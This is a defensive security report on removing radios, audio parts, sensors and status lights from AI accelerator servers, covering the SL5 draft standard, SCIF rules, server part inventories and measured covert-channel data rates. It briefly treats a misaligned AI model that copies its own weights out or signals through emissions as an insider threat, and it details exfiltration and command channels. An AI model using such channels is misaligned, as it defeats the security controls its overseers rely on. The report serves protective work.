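# Removing radios, speakers, microphones, sensors and indicator lights from AI servers

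## Why remove these parts from a server, and who requires it?

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. Governments keep classified networks behind air gaps, and some security specialists now propose the same isolation for the data centers where AI companies train and run their most capable models. But a computer without network connections can still have parts that emit or pick up signals, such as a Wi-Fi chip, a speaker, a microphone, a temperature sensor or a front-panel light. Software on an isolated machine could send data through some of these parts and receive instructions through others. One defence is to use stripped servers, in which the manufacturer or owner has removed or permanently disabled the radios, audio parts, unneeded sensors and visible indicator lights.

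The case for removing these parts assumes that hostile software is already running on the server. Even a computer with no outside connection can be infected in many ways. Intellipedia's *Air-Gapped Network Threats*, a page from the US intelligence agencies' internal encyclopedia that The Intercept published, lists tampering in the supply chain, malicious code in the BIOS (the firmware that starts a computer), doctored peripherals, infected removable media and wireless hardware left enabled.

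An AI data center has to bring in training data, software libraries and spare parts, and any of these can carry an attack. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) gives the example of torchtriton, a malicious package that attackers slipped into the supply chain of PyTorch, a framework many developers use to build AI models, in December 2022. Staff at an air-gapped site who imported the affected build would have carried the package across the gap themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also classes a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider.

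### Covert channels, side channels and the two directions

A covert channel is a path by which software deliberately sends or receives data through something not built for communication. A side channel is an unintended leak, such as flicker or radio noise, from which an observer infers what a machine is computing. The same physical signal can be either one. For example, a graphics card gives off radio noise whenever it works, and an eavesdropper who learns something from that noise is using a side channel. If malware makes the card work in long and short bursts to spell out a password, the noise becomes a covert channel.

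CPS-VO's *SoS Musings #34*, an article from an online community of security researchers, describes several demonstrations by Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In AirHopper, a mobile phone's FM receiver picks up data from the radio emissions of an air-gapped computer's monitor, video card or cable. In MOSQUITO, two air-gapped computers up to nine meters apart use their speakers to exchange data by ultrasound. Removing the speakers stops MOSQUITO but does little about AirHopper, which doesn't need any part that a server could do without. Removing parts is therefore mostly a defence against covert channels, and it works only against those that depend on a removable part.

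Such a channel can carry data out of the server or into it. When an attacker uses it to steal data, the speed they need depends on how much they want to take. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, about thirty billion times smaller. A channel that is far too slow for the weights may still be fast enough for the key that decrypts them, and a thief who already holds an encrypted copy needs only that key.

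An attacker who sends signals into the server wants to give commands, and a useful command can be very short, such as wake up, stop, or corrupt this training run. Without a way to receive commands, malware behind an air gap has to follow a plan that its makers fixed in advance, for a network they may never have seen. The aIR-Jumper attack, also described in the CPS-VO article, works in both directions through the infrared lights of surveillance cameras. Most parts work mainly in one direction, as when a microphone or temperature sensor receives signals or an indicator light sends them, but a Wi-Fi chip does both.

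### The server and its management controller

This report covers accelerator servers, or nodes, which are single servers that hold AI chips such as GPUs. In newer systems, where a whole rack works as one computer, the equivalent unit is one compute tray. Fast links connect the accelerators inside a node, and a high-speed network connects the nodes across racks, so tens of thousands of chips can work on one model.

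Each node also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which controls power, fans, sensors and lights even when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart and repair machines remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC runs independently of the server's operating system, has its own management network, can change BIOS settings and install firmware, and collects readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. They list several known weaknesses, including insecure interfaces that allow full remote access and attacks that move from the BMC into the main system.

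An intruder who takes over the BMC can therefore receive data through the sensors and send it out through the lights, without supervision by the operating system. This is also the best argument for removing parts rather than switching them off, because a firmware setting is reliable only if the firmware has not been tampered with, and the BMC can rewrite firmware.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force makes the most direct demand for removal. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed level of protection meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report that identified 38 distinct attack vectors and set out five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute, a US non-profit, hosts the Task Force, which wants American AI labs to be able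 to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the Task Force's standard came out in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. Its contributors include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, though according to the acknowledgments, being listed does not mean endorsing everything in the document.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's infrastructure. Turning off a server's Wi-Fi chip is probably enough against ordinary criminals, but a defender should expect an attacker this capable to try turning it back on.

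The draft divides a site into zones. A Red Zone is a hardened enclosure where people or machines may process or store protected information, and all hardware on the SL5 network must be inside one. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. Within the SL5 network, the systems that handle the weights of the most sensitive models sit in Weight Enclaves, which have a hardware cap on how much data can leave. The cap is meant to protect the weights even if every other defence fails, by making it take impractically long to copy them out. But it only limits data that passes through it, so a radio inside the enclave could send data out around it.

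Control SC-15(3) forbids wireless devices and "collaborative computing devices" in Red Zones. The draft lists cameras, microphones and video conferencing as examples of the latter. The control covers all systems and devices in the zone and requires all equipment to use wired connections, with "wireless capabilities physically removed or disabled". The chapter on building construction repeats the ban on wireless devices.

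That "or" makes the draft ambiguous. If "physically" applies to both verbs, the owner has to take the chip off the board or disable it just as permanently, such as by cutting its power supply. If it applies only to "removed", a BIOS setting would be enough. The two readings lead to very different purchase orders. Only the strict reading seems to make sense given the attacker described in the draft's opening pages.

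Removing a server's radio adds protection even in a shielded room, because shielding works only while the door is shut and the seals are good, and technicians open racks. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding for Red Zones and shielded racks for Weight Enclave systems that process the protected models. The specification is 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion and covers the usual Wi-Fi bands. They require the racks partly because an advanced AI model might modulate its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to communicate. Their draft leaves open whether the racks need the full specification or a reduced one, so removing the radio also guards against weaker rack shielding.

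### Where the rule comes from

Thiergart and colleagues took the content from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, and the format from a federal catalogue of security controls.

The room is a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for SCIFs in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. Under the directive, US intelligence agencies may process, store, use or discuss a particularly sensitive class of intelligence only in an accredited SCIF, and all SCIFs must meet uniform requirements.

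Those requirements are in a companion document, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). It prohibits bringing a radio transmitter into a SCIF unless a competent authority has judged that, after any mitigation, it poses a low risk to classified information, and the official who accredits the room has approved it. The document separately warns that portable electronic devices can often interact with other information systems and so make an attack possible. The SL5 rule is stricter in one respect, because it has no provision for approving a low-risk transmitter. A server with a built-in Wi-Fi chip would count as a transmitter under any ordinary reading of the 2010 text, although the text was evidently written with rooms and what people carry into them in mind.

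The National Counterintelligence and Security Center gives detailed guidance in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), version 1.5.1. The SL5 draft cites the previous edition, from March 2020. Both editions may be out of date. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that ODNI overhauled the SCIF rules in 2025, in the largest update since 2010, and made radio shielding part of the walls, ceilings and doors. The firm says many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. The alert describes changes to buildings and does not cover components inside a computer.

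New Zealand has a similar rule. Its signals intelligence agency, GCSB, warns in its security manual for government agencies that many radio devices can connect to IT equipment and bridge an air gap. Agencies must therefore keep such devices out of secure areas that handle information classified Confidential or higher, unless the accrediting authority allows them in.

The SL5 draft takes its format from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a short instruction, often with blanks for an organization to fill in. The draft is an overlay on the catalogue, which means it repeats selected controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. Four of NIST's controls are relevant to server parts.

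- **AC-18(3), wireless.** myctrl.tools' *AC-18(3) Disable Wireless Networking* reproduces NIST's wording. Organizations must disable, "when not intended for use, wireless networking capabilities embedded within system components", and must do so before they issue or deploy the equipment. This is the closest fit to a Wi-Fi chip on a server board, and it asks for disabling, with no mention of removal.
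- **SC-15, collaborative devices.** The base control, which *SC-15 Collaborative Computing Devices and Applications* reproduces, prohibits remote activation of cameras, microphones and similar equipment, apart from exceptions that the organization defines. Its enhancement SC-15(3), the one in the SL5 draft, has organizations "disable or remove" them in secure work areas.
- **SC-42, sensors.** An organization can use this control to keep devices with environmental sensing capabilities out of places that it names. NIST wrote it with phones and tablets in mind.
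- **CM-7, least functionality.** A system should provide only the capabilities that its mission needs. Of this family the SL5 draft includes only CM-7(5), which governs what software may run.

The SL5 draft does not include AC-18 or SC-42. Later versions may add them, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the Task Force plans to build the full standard on existing high-security baselines. NIST's moderate and high baselines already include AC-18(3).

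None of these documents requires a commercial AI company with no government secrets to remove these parts from its servers. ICD 705 applies to intelligence facilities, companies outside government can use NIST's guidance voluntarily, and the SL5 Standard is a non-profit's draft.

### Parts that the SL5 draft leaves out

The draft mentions wireless devices, cameras and microphones, but not indicator lights, speakers or temperature sensors. A web edition dated June 4, 2026 is still version 0.1, the same as in March, and its chapter on construction, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same sentence on wireless devices.

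| Part | Main direction | Treatment in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and other radios | Both | Banned from Red Zones |
| Microphones, cameras | Inward | Banned as collaborative devices |
| Speakers | Outward | Not named; walls must dampen sound |
| Indicator lights | Outward | Not named; no windows, or shielded ones where safety codes require them |
| Temperature sensors | Inward | Not named |

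The most likely explanation is the rule's origin. NIST's stated concern in SC-15(3) is eavesdropping on conversations, so it makes sense to ban microphones and cameras but not speakers or status lights, which don't overhear anyone. The base control even requires an explicit signal to people in the room when a camera or microphone is active, and that signal is often a light. The draft applies this control to machines signaling to other machines, a problem NIST had not designed it to address.

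The omission may not be very serious for an attacker outside the building, because Red Zones have sound-dampening walls and normally no windows, which should stop light and sound at the perimeter. It could be more serious inside, because a Weight Enclave and the less restricted part of the SL5 network can share a facility. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If it gets only a rack, a server inside the enclave could be a meter or two from one outside it, where AI-written experiments run without full human review. A signal between the two would bypass the bandwidth cap. With cameras and microphones removed, few devices could still pick up a blinking light, mainly a smuggled phone or a hidden implant (a secretly added component). Temperature sensors are harder to dismiss, because the BMCs on both sides of the boundary read them as part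 of normal operation.

NIST's own analysis of AI data centers does not mention radios, microphones, speakers or indicator lights. Guo and Tomlinson published it as a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026, and NIST took comments until September 25. The draft discusses BMC attacks, hardware backdoors and side channels between customers who share a machine, and it mentions that operators sometimes use physical air gaps. It omits radios and the other parts partly because it covers the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. A Wi-Fi chip on a server board does not fit neatly into the scope of either effort, since the chip is in the computing environment but the decision to order a board without it belongs to the supply chain.

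## Which radios, audio parts, sensors and lights do AI servers contain?

Most AI servers built for racks have no Wi-Fi chip, microphone or speaker. They have dozens of sensors, most of which they need to run safely. A compute tray can also have around two dozen lights.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, are useful examples because several companies publish manuals for their own versions. Each is a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one computer. The *Hardware* chapter of NVIDIA's GB200 guide lists 18 compute trays with two CPUs and four GPUs each, nine switch trays for NVLink (the fast link between GPUs), two switches for the management network and eight power shelves. Meta (2024) announced that it would release its variant, Catalina, to the Open Compute Project (OCP), the industry body that publishes shared hardware specifications. Companies also still sell servers with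 eight GPUs in one box, such as NVIDIA's DGX B300 and Lenovo's SR680a V3.

### Radios

Lenovo's *Compute tray front view* lists eight drive bays, USB and micro-USB sockets, a Mini DisplayPort for a monitor, two network jacks for management, a network adapter, and two cards with high-speed network ports on the front of a GB300 tray. Every network connection uses a cable, as on the GB200 tray in NVIDIA's guide. Supermicro's *SuperServer ARS-121GL-NBO-LCC Quick Reference Guide* (2026) has a diagram of what connects to each processor in its own GB200 tray, and the diagram shows no wireless parts.

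The firmware is another source of information about the hardware. A BMC's operating system needs a file called a device tree, which specifies what connects to the chip's pins. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware project, publishes the device tree for Catalina. Huang (2026), in *ARM*, proposed adding one to Linux for the compute tray of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300 generation. Neither file lists a radio.

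These files don't prove that the trays contain no radio, because they cover only what the BMC deals with and would not show a radio on the main processor's USB or PCIe connections. But a radio inside a metal case needs an antenna that reaches outside it, and in most countries a transmitter also needs certification, so a manufacturer would have little reason to fit one and leave it out of the manual. (A radio hidden by an attacker is a different problem.) The SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices should therefore cost the buyer of these trays almost nothing.

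The main exception among servers is Quick Sync 2, a small optional module for Dell's PowerEdge range. It has Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which let a technician at the rack check and configure the server from a phone. It connects to iDRAC, Dell's version of the BMC, so the radio connects directly to the computer that an intruder would most like to control. According to ManualsHive's *iDRAC Quick Sync 2 indicator codes*, a copy of a page from a Dell manual, the module sits in the control panel on the server's left side and has its own button and light. It is off by default, and the technician presses the button to turn it on. If the light stays off, Dell advises reseating the panel's flexible cable, so the radio is evidently on the panel and not on the main board.

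That button is a strong safeguard only if it directly connects power to the radio. If it just sends a request to the firmware, compromised firmware could turn on the radio without anyone touching the server. The simplest solution is not to order the module. A buyer of Dell servers should check the quotation for it, since a control panel is easy to overlook.

Wireless is much more common in AI machines made for a desk. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer for developers, has built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so an engineer who brings one into an isolated site also brings in a radio, even if the company ordered its racks without radios. Other rack equipment can have radios too. Some electronic door locks read radio cards, some asset tags transmit their location, and some power strips and temperature monitors can report wirelessly. None of these items is on the server's bill of materials (the list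 of its components), so an order for stripped servers would not exclude them.

### Audio parts

The manuals and design files for the GB200, GB300 and Catalina trays don't list any microphones or speakers. The MOSQUITO attack needs speakers, so it wouldn't work on these trays.

A buzzer is more plausible. Many server motherboards have a small one, usually soldered on, that beeps when a component fails or the machine cannot start. On Catalina, one of the BMC's control lines is named BMC_ID_BEEP_SEL. The name could refer to a buzzer or be left over from an earlier board, and OpenBMC's file has no buzzer entry that would confirm either. To find out, a buyer would have to ask the manufacturer or look at the board.

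GPUs with display outputs usually contain an audio circuit, because HDMI and DisplayPort cables carry sound along with the picture. Nobody can take this circuit off the board, because it is inside the GPU. It only sends digital audio down the cable, so it can't make a sound unless someone attaches a monitor with speakers. The GPUs in an NVL72 rack have no display outputs of their own. The Mini DisplayPort on the front of the tray appears to carry the BMC's basic video signal, which technicians use when they work on a machine in person.

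### How the BMC connects to lights and sensors

Catalina and Vera Rubin both use the AST2600, a BMC chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. Supermicro says it also uses this chip in several generations of its ordinary servers, from X12 to X14 and H12 to H14. In a presentation on Catalina's hardware, Meta (2025) lists a DC-SCM among the tray's boards. This is a plug-in card that follows an OCP standard and holds the BMC.

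The chip turns lights on and off through control lines, which are connections that firmware can set to high or low voltage, or read as inputs. In the simplest arrangement, one pin controls one light, as with Catalina's locator light.

Big servers need more lines than the chip has convenient pins for, so the AST2600 can also send the values for many lines one after another over a few wires. Small chips elsewhere on the board, called shift registers, then put each value on its own line. The Linux kernel's *Aspeed SGPIO controller* lists two sets of these serial lines for the AST2600, one of 128 and one of 80. The newer AST2700 has two sets of 256. On the GB200, the locator, fault and power lights are on lines 27, 29 and 31 of one set, according to Linux kernel code reviewed by Kozlowski (2025) in *ARM*.

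Vera Rubin uses a third method, in which the BMC sends commands to a separate chip with 16 lines. Huang's file puts the power, locator, fault and warning lights on one such chip, along with the power button and the reset line for another management controller. A manufacturer that left off this chip to remove the lights would also lose the button and the reset line, so it makes more sense to leave off only the lights.

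Chen (2025), in *ARM*, describes a single light on Meta's Santa Barbara board that shows whether the power is on and blinks when a technician needs to locate the machine. A programmable logic chip between the BMC and the light selects which of the two to display.

A buyer can't count the lights reliably from these files. Catalina's file has four entries under "leds", but two have names ending in "noled" and seem to be status signals with no light attached. Eight other lines, named LED_POSTCODE_0 to LED_POSTCODE_7, aren't among those entries but probably drive a row of small lights that show how far the machine has got in starting up.

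The BMC also has analog inputs, which measure voltage instead of just detecting whether it is high or low. The AST2600 has 16 of them with a resolution of 10 bits, or 1,024 possible readings, according to the Linux kernel's *ADC that forms part of an ASPEED server management processor*. Catalina uses nine, and eight of those have a 1.8-volt reference, so each step on those eight is just under 2 millivolts. Firmware can set upper and lower limits for each input, and the chip raises an alert when the voltage goes outside them.

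Servers normally use these inputs to check that the supply voltages on the board are correct. But the chip measures any voltage at the pin, whether it comes from a power supply or an amplified microphone. Catalina leaves seven inputs unused, which matters mainly when looking for hidden parts. Not every board makes all 16 available. Advantech's *SOM-RM10* (2025), a data sheet for a ready-made BMC module with the AST2600, lists ten analog inputs, eight fan-speed inputs and 23 control lines.

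A rack contains many more BMCs than compute trays. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack, each compute tray has three BMCs, one of its own and one on each of its two network adapters, and each switch tray has one. The rack's 63 BMCs are all on the same management network. An inventory that covers only the main BMC in each tray will miss the sensors and lights that the others control.

### Sensors

OpenBMC's file for Catalina lists five separate temperature sensors, on the power distribution board, the front input/output board, the management card and two network cards. The processors and GPUs also measure their own temperatures. In the NVL72 design, a second controller, called the host management controller, works alongside the BMC. Huang's file labels one of the connections between them a "sensor proxy", which suggests that the BMC gets many of its readings through that connection.

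Another eleven chips on Catalina measure power. Most use a resistor with a very small, known resistance in the supply line. Current through the resistor causes a slight drop in voltage, and the chip calculates the current from the drop. For example, a current of 10 amps through one of Catalina's 2-milliohm resistors produces a drop of 20 millivolts. The BMC can use these readings to determine how much power a group of components is using and whether something has shorted.

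Liquid-cooled trays still need fans. Open Compute Project's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision* describes Clemente, Meta's tray for the GB300, in which liquid cools the CPUs, GPUs and switch and air cools everything else. A fan sends out pulses as it turns, and the BMC counts them to measure the fan's speed. The AST2600 can track up to 16 fans, according to the Linux kernel's *Kernel driver aspeed-g6-pwm-tach*, and Catalina has lines to detect eight.

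Catalina also has eight lines for leak alarms and four that show whether the leak-sensing cables are plugged in. Switch trays have a leak-detection socket too, as Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray front view* shows. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts. NVIDIA's reasons for detecting leaks early include safety and preventing equipment damage.

A server needs nearly all of these sensors. The BMC uses temperature readings to set fan speeds, and without them a tray whose cooling failed could overheat and destroy itself. Without current readings, the BMC could miss a fault until something burned. Many of the sensors are also inside other chips, including the GPUs, so the owner cannot remove them.

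The temperature sensor on the front board is probably the best candidate for removal. Its position suggests that it measures the incoming air, and if so, the building's thermometers could partly replace it. It is also one of the easier sensors for someone outside the tray to influence. But removing it would leave dozens of other sensors, so the benefit would be small unless the designers also restricted which software could read them.

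A case-opening switch is the only sensor on the usual list that a server can easily run without. Catalina's device tree does not list one, although many conventional servers offer it. A security-conscious buyer might want to add one, because it can record that somebody opened the machine.

### Lights on a tray, in a rack and in a hall

According to Lenovo's *Compute tray LEDs*, a GB300 compute tray has one light each for power, system faults and the NVLink connection, plus a blue locator light that blinks so that a technician can find the right tray. Each high-speed network port has a light for its connection. Each drive has one light for its health and another for its activity.

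A tray with eight drives and four of these ports has 24 lights if each port has only one: four system lights, two per drive and one per port. Supermicro's GB200 tray has the same system and drive lights, so the arrangement probably comes from NVIDIA's reference design.

Software can affect most of these lights, but not always through the BMC. The activity light on a drive blinks when the drive is busy, so any program that can read and write files can make it blink. An administrator can make a network port's light blink with a command meant for locating the port.

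Power supplies run their own firmware. Lenovo's *Power shelf front view* lists two lights on each of a shelf's six power supplies and one on the shelf's controller. One of the lights on each supply blinks amber when the supply is in bootloader mode, a state for loading new firmware, so the supply's own electronics must control it. A rule that covers only the BMC would not cover these lights. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray LEDs* lists seven more lights on each switch tray, including four that show the state of the NVLink connections.

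| Part of the rack | Lights on each | Number in a rack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 24 | 18 | 432 |
| NVLink switch tray | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| Power shelf | 13 | 8 | 104 |
| **Whole rack** | | | **599** |

Drives account for 288 of the 599 lights, or almost half. With four drives of this type per tray, as in NVIDIA's own GB200 trays, the rack would have 455 lights. Lenovo also offers its GB300 rack with six power shelves instead of eight, which removes another 26 lights.

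On the other hand, the table leaves out the two management switches and the small lights on ordinary network jacks. Lenovo's *Server rear view* describes two lights on the management jack of another server. If all three of these jacks on a GB300 tray have two lights each, the compute trays alone add 108 lights, and the rack total passes 700. About 600 lights per rack is a reasonable working figure.

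NVIDIA's *Appendix B* describes GB300 clusters of one to eight racks. The largest has 144 compute trays and, at 600 lights per rack, about 4,800 lights. A hall with 500 racks would have 9,000 compute trays, 36,000 GPUs and roughly 300,000 lights. At the GB200's 120 kilowatts per rack, it would use about 60 megawatts, which is well within the range of a large AI data center. Covering that many lights by hand would take a lot of work, and someone would also have to cover the lights on any replacement drive or power supply that had them.

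Servers with eight GPUs tend to have more power supplies per GPU than NVL72 racks. The DGX B300 has 12, all with status lights, according to NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement*. A hall with 36,000 GPUs would have 54,000 power supplies if it used these servers, compared with 24,000 if it used NVL72 racks. Lenovo's *Power supply LEDs* describes three lights on each power supply in the SR680a V3.

Newer racks may need fewer power supplies. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) specifies six 18.4-kilowatt supplies per shelf. The supplies in the GB200's shelf provide 5.5 kilowatts each, so delivering the same power takes less than a third as many of the newer supplies.

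### The inventory

In this table, "standard" means that the part is normal in current AI servers for racks.

| Part | Purpose | Present? | How it is attached | What controls or reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on the server board | Cable-free networking | Absent from the trays described here | None | None |
| Dell Quick Sync 2 | Servicing by phone | Optional on some Dell servers | Module in the control panel | Button on the panel; works with the BMC |
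| Microphone, speaker | Sound input and output | Absent from the trays described here | None | None |
| Buzzer | Fault alarms | Depends on the motherboard | Usually soldered | Firmware |
| GPU audio | Sound for a monitor | Only with display outputs | Circuit inside the GPU | Main operating system |
| Temperature sensors | Cooling, emergency shutdown | Standard; needed | Soldered, or inside other chips | BMC, partly through other controllers |
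| Voltage and current sensors | Power control, fault detection | Standard; needed | Soldered, or inside the BMC and power supplies | BMC and power supply firmware |
| Fan-speed sensors | Detecting failed fans | Standard with fans; needed | Inside the fan | BMC |
| Leak sensors | Protecting liquid-cooled equipment | Standard with liquid cooling; needed | Plug-in cable | BMC |
| Case-opening switch | Detecting tampering | No line for one on Catalina; common elsewhere | Switch on the case | Usually the BMC |
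| Power, locator and fault lights | Showing status, finding a machine | Standard | Soldered to a board | BMC, sometimes through a logic chip |
| NVLink and network lights | Showing connections | Standard | At the port or on the front panel | Mostly the network hardware |
| Drive lights | Showing health and activity | Standard | In the drive or its bay | Drive, main software and BMC |
| Power supply lights | Showing power and faults | Standard | Inside the supply | Power supply firmware |

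## How much data could pass through these parts?

A Wi-Fi chip could send the weights of a large model out of a building in a few hours. A single indicator light would need decades to send the same weights, but it could send an encryption key in less than a second. Researchers have measured data rates from 1 to 100,000 bits per second for lights and speakers.

Mordechai Guri's team, which built AirHopper and MOSQUITO, did most of this work. The experiments described here used desktop computers, laptops, home routers, keyboards, a desk phone and other small devices. None used a server, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an AI server could do.

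How fast a light can send data depends heavily on the receiver. A light sensor turns brightness into an electrical signal, which other equipment can measure up to a million times a second. An ordinary video camera takes 30 to 240 pictures a second. The same light can therefore send data dozens of times faster to a sensor than to a camera.

### Results with a fast light sensor

The best-known figure, 4,000 bits per second, comes from a hard drive's activity light. *LED-it-GO* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on three desktop PCs with red, blue and white lights. The program controlling the lights needed no administrator rights. People can't see the flicker above roughly 400 blinks a second.

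The 4,000 figure is closer to an upper limit than to the speed of a real file transfer. The team measured a repeating on-off pattern at that rate, with the sensor between zero and several meters from the light. *LaserShark* (Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares many such channels and lists no error rate for this one.

*CTRL-ALT-LED* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2019) reported similar speeds for keyboard lights. Using all three lights, the four USB keyboards tested sent between 3,411 and 5,155 bits per second. Between 1.2% and 6.7% of the bits were wrong, so an attacker would have to use some of that capacity to correct errors. With simple on-off signals, the rates were 1,666 to 2,697 bits per second. AI servers normally run without a keyboard, but the trays have USB sockets, and a technician working on a server in person may plug a keyboard in.

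*xLED* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017) tested the status lights of three home Wi-Fi routers and got more than 1,000 bits per second from each light. The fastest transmission from a single light ran at 3,555 bits per second with an error rate below 5%, although the test message was only 32 bits long.

None of these numbers is a physical limit. Kühnapfel and colleagues received 100,000 bits per second from one green light on an office desk phone 25 meters away, with about one wrong bit in a thousand. They used a telescope and a more sensitive type of sensor, and they sent the data in blocks of 1,000 bytes, which is much more realistic than a blinking pattern. At 30 meters, reception failed completely. In a separate laboratory test, the phone's lights responded to signals that changed millions of times a second. The sensor limited the rate, and a better one would probably raise it.

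### Results with an ordinary camera

A camera needs at least two frames to recognize each bit, so its frame rate limits how fast it can receive data. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can receive about 15 bits per second from one light, and one that takes 240 can receive about 120. In LED-it-GO, Guri and colleagues received 15 bits per second with a security camera, a webcam and a camera built into a pair of glasses, 15 to 60 with a phone, and 100 to 120 with a GoPro action camera.

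Distance limits the data rate less than one might expect. Using an iPhone 11, Kühnapfel and colleagues received 119 bits per second from two routers and the desk phone, both at 2 meters indoors and at 40 meters outdoors, where they held binoculars in front of the iPhone. Their test ground was no longer than 40 meters, so they tested no farther. In the keyboard study by Guri and colleagues, a phone camera received 30 bits per second with at most 1% errors at up to 9.5 meters from three of the keyboards and up to 6.5 meters from the fourth, which had dimmer lights.

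A cheap camera in a normal room can receive data much less reliably. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Exfiltration of Data from Air-gapped Networks via Unmodulated LED Status Indicators*, hung a household security camera from the ceiling of an open-plan office and pointed it at a keyboard light. At 2.5 meters, fewer than 10% of bits were wrong in most tests. At 5 meters, more than 33% were wrong in every test, and at that error rate the attacker has to send more than 12 bits to get one through. But Zhou and colleagues were trying to signal with a light that normally stays on, without anyone in the office noticing. Signaling is easier to hide in a data hall, where many lights already blink.

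The data rate of a network card's lights depends mainly on how much control the attacker has over them. Guri (2022), in *ETHERLED*, reached 100 bits per second by controlling the card's driver or firmware, but only 1 or 2 with the ordinary commands an administrator would use. A 4,096-bit key takes about 40 seconds at the higher speed and more than an hour at 1 bit per second. Guri lists working distances of 10 meters for a webcam, 30 for a phone or surveillance camera and 50 for a GoPro. He ran the tests on PCs and laptops.

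The gap between 2 and 100 bits per second is a reason to protect the firmware of an AI server's network adapters, and of the BMCs on those adapters, as carefully as the firmware of its main BMC.

| Part | Receiver | Bits per second | Distance | Equipment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive light | Light sensor | Up to 4,000 | Up to several meters | Three desktop PCs |
| Keyboard, three lights | Light sensor | 3,411–5,155 | Not stated | Four USB keyboards |
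| Router light | Light sensor | 1,000–3,555 | Not stated | Three home routers |
| Desk-phone light | Sensitive sensor with telescope | 100,000 | 25 m | One office phone |
| Drive light | Cameras | 15–120 | 8 m in one example | Three desktop PCs |
| Keyboard light | Phone camera | 30 | 6.5–9.5 m | Four USB keyboards |
| Router and desk-phone lights | Phone camera | 119 | 2–40 m | Two routers, one phone |
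| Network-card light | Cameras | 1–100 | 10–50 m | PCs and laptops |

### Would a server's lights be as fast?

Guri's papers list servers among the machines at risk, which is reasonable because servers have the same kinds of lights. The speeds reported in the papers may not apply to servers, though.

On the desktop PCs, the motherboard switched the drive light on whenever the disk was busy, so short reads produced short blinks. In a GB300 tray, the light is in the drive or its bay, and the drive's firmware may control how it blinks. If the firmware blinks the light a few times a second for as long as the drive is busy, software can only start and stop the blinking, and the channel carries a few bits per second at most. A buyer could test a particular drive with a light sensor in an afternoon.

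The lights that the BMC controls could blink faster. On the GB200, 128 control lines share a few wires. If those wires carried a million values a second, for example, each light would get a new value about 7,800 times a second. That is faster than the drive light in LED-it-GO, although the BMC's software might not keep up. A light controlled through a programmable logic chip, such as the one on Meta's Santa Barbara board, could be much slower if the chip sets the blinking speed itself.

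### Speakers and microphones

Sound channels are slower than the light channels that use a sensor, but they don't need a clear view of the machine. Kühnapfel and colleagues list two results for MOSQUITO, 10 bits per second at 9 meters and 166 bits per second at closer range, both with an error rate of about 1%. They also list an earlier experiment by Deshotels (2014), in which a microphone picked up ultrasound from a speaker 25 meters away with a 10% error rate. In LED-it-GO, Guri's team puts sound channels below 100 bits per second, with a range of about 15 meters.

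At 10 bits per second, sending a 256-bit key by sound takes about 26 seconds. A phone in someone's pocket could receive it, which makes sound more convenient than light for an insider who can't stand in front of a rack with a camera. But these measurements weren't taken in data halls, where fans are loud.

MOSQUITO also shows that a speaker can receive. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, a survey of attacks on isolated networks, explains that the malware on the receiving computer uses its speaker as a microphone. A rule that bans microphones and permits speakers, like the one in the SL5 draft, therefore leaves a way to send commands in. The NVL72 trays have neither part, so the gap matters mostly for workstations, monitors and other equipment in the same room. (Malware can also make sounds with fans and hard drives, which removing the speakers does nothing to prevent.)

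### A light that receives commands

An indicator light can also receive data. It produces a small current when a strong beam hits it, and if it connects directly to a processor pin that can also act as an input, firmware can detect the change. Kühnapfel and colleagues used this effect to send data into a device by laser at 18,200 bits per second over 25 meters, with no bit errors in ten repetitions. The same rate worked at 30 meters, but only 13,300 bits per second was possible at 35 meters, and transmission failed at 40.

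The receiver in those tests was a small Raspberry Pi computer that the team had fitted with the same type of lights as the desk phone. Unmodified products were slower. At a distance of 30 centimeters, two home routers received 3,333 and 4,000 bits per second, and the desk phone received 1,000. The phone has an extra component that smooths the signal. When the team added the same component to the long-distance setup, the rate dropped to 200 bits per second, but the signal reached 40 meters. Even 200 bits per second is enough for a command such as "stop" or "start sending".

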